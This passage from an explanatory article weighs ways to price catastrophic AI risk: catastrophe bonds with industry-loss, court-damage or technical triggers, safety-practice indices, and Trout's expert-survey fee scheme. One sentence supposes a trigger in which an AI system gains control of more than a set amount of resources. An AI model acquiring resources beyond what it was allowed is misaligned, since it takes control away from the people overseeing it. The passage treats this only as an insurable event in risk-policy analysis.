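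The first bonds would be fairly small. If five developers each paid about $10m a year, their combined $50m would buy $350m to $500m of cover at those rates. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years. Even $5bn would cover only 0.5% of a $1tn loss.

Even a small bond could put a price on a very large loss. One of the triggers in the proposal is the total loss from AI across the industry. In principle, a $50m bond could be written to pay out only if that total exceeded $100bn, 2,000 times the size of the bond. This trigger would also avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, one of the filters that keep harm out of a liability layer. But if the chance of such a loss were 0.004% a year, as on the invented curve, the expected payout would be $2,000 a year. Investors who wanted at least 1% a year for tying up their money would charge at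 least $500,000 a year, so nearly all of the price would be loading.

The bond could instead be triggered by court-awarded damages, which would tie its payout closely to actual liability, but investors might wait years to learn whether they had lost money. A technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, could allow a quick payout. The bond's price would then reflect the chance of that event, which might cause little damage or a great deal.

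The loading would probably include compensation for the risk of losing money on shares at the same time, which hurricane bonds mostly avoid. The AI Frontiers article predicts that a disaster large enough to trigger a payout would also push down the price of AI shares. Investors who own those shares would lose twice, so they would want this compensation even if they agreed with the modelled probability. The article suggests that they could offset the risk by betting against technology shares, but the cost of doing so would affect what they charged for the bond.

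The proposal also links each developer's payments to an index of its safety practices. This could reward safer developers, but it would weaken comparisons between their prices. If the index adds two percentage points to one developer's payments, that difference comes from the people who built the index. An outsider would learn more from the bonds' later trading prices, because investors could pay less for a bond if they thought the index had underestimated the risk.

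AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale would also suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale, like an insurer's refusal to quote, could have other causes, such as distrust of the trigger. It would be better evidence that investors thought the risk was high if the same investors bought a bond that had the same trigger but paid them more.

### Fees without a market price

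Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a different source of estimates, expert surveys, for risks that private markets can't cover, including existential ones. The government would promise to pay for the damage and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk estimated from the surveys. The experts, including the developers themselves, would be surveyed using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

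Researchers can survey experts about a $1tn loss or human extinction without finding an insurer or investor able to pay for it, and the answers needn't include a charge for capital. But each expert's reward would depend on the other experts' answers, because the disaster would usually come too late to be used for scoring. If they all underestimated the risk, they could still collect their rewards before the disaster, and taxpayers and victims would bear the losses.
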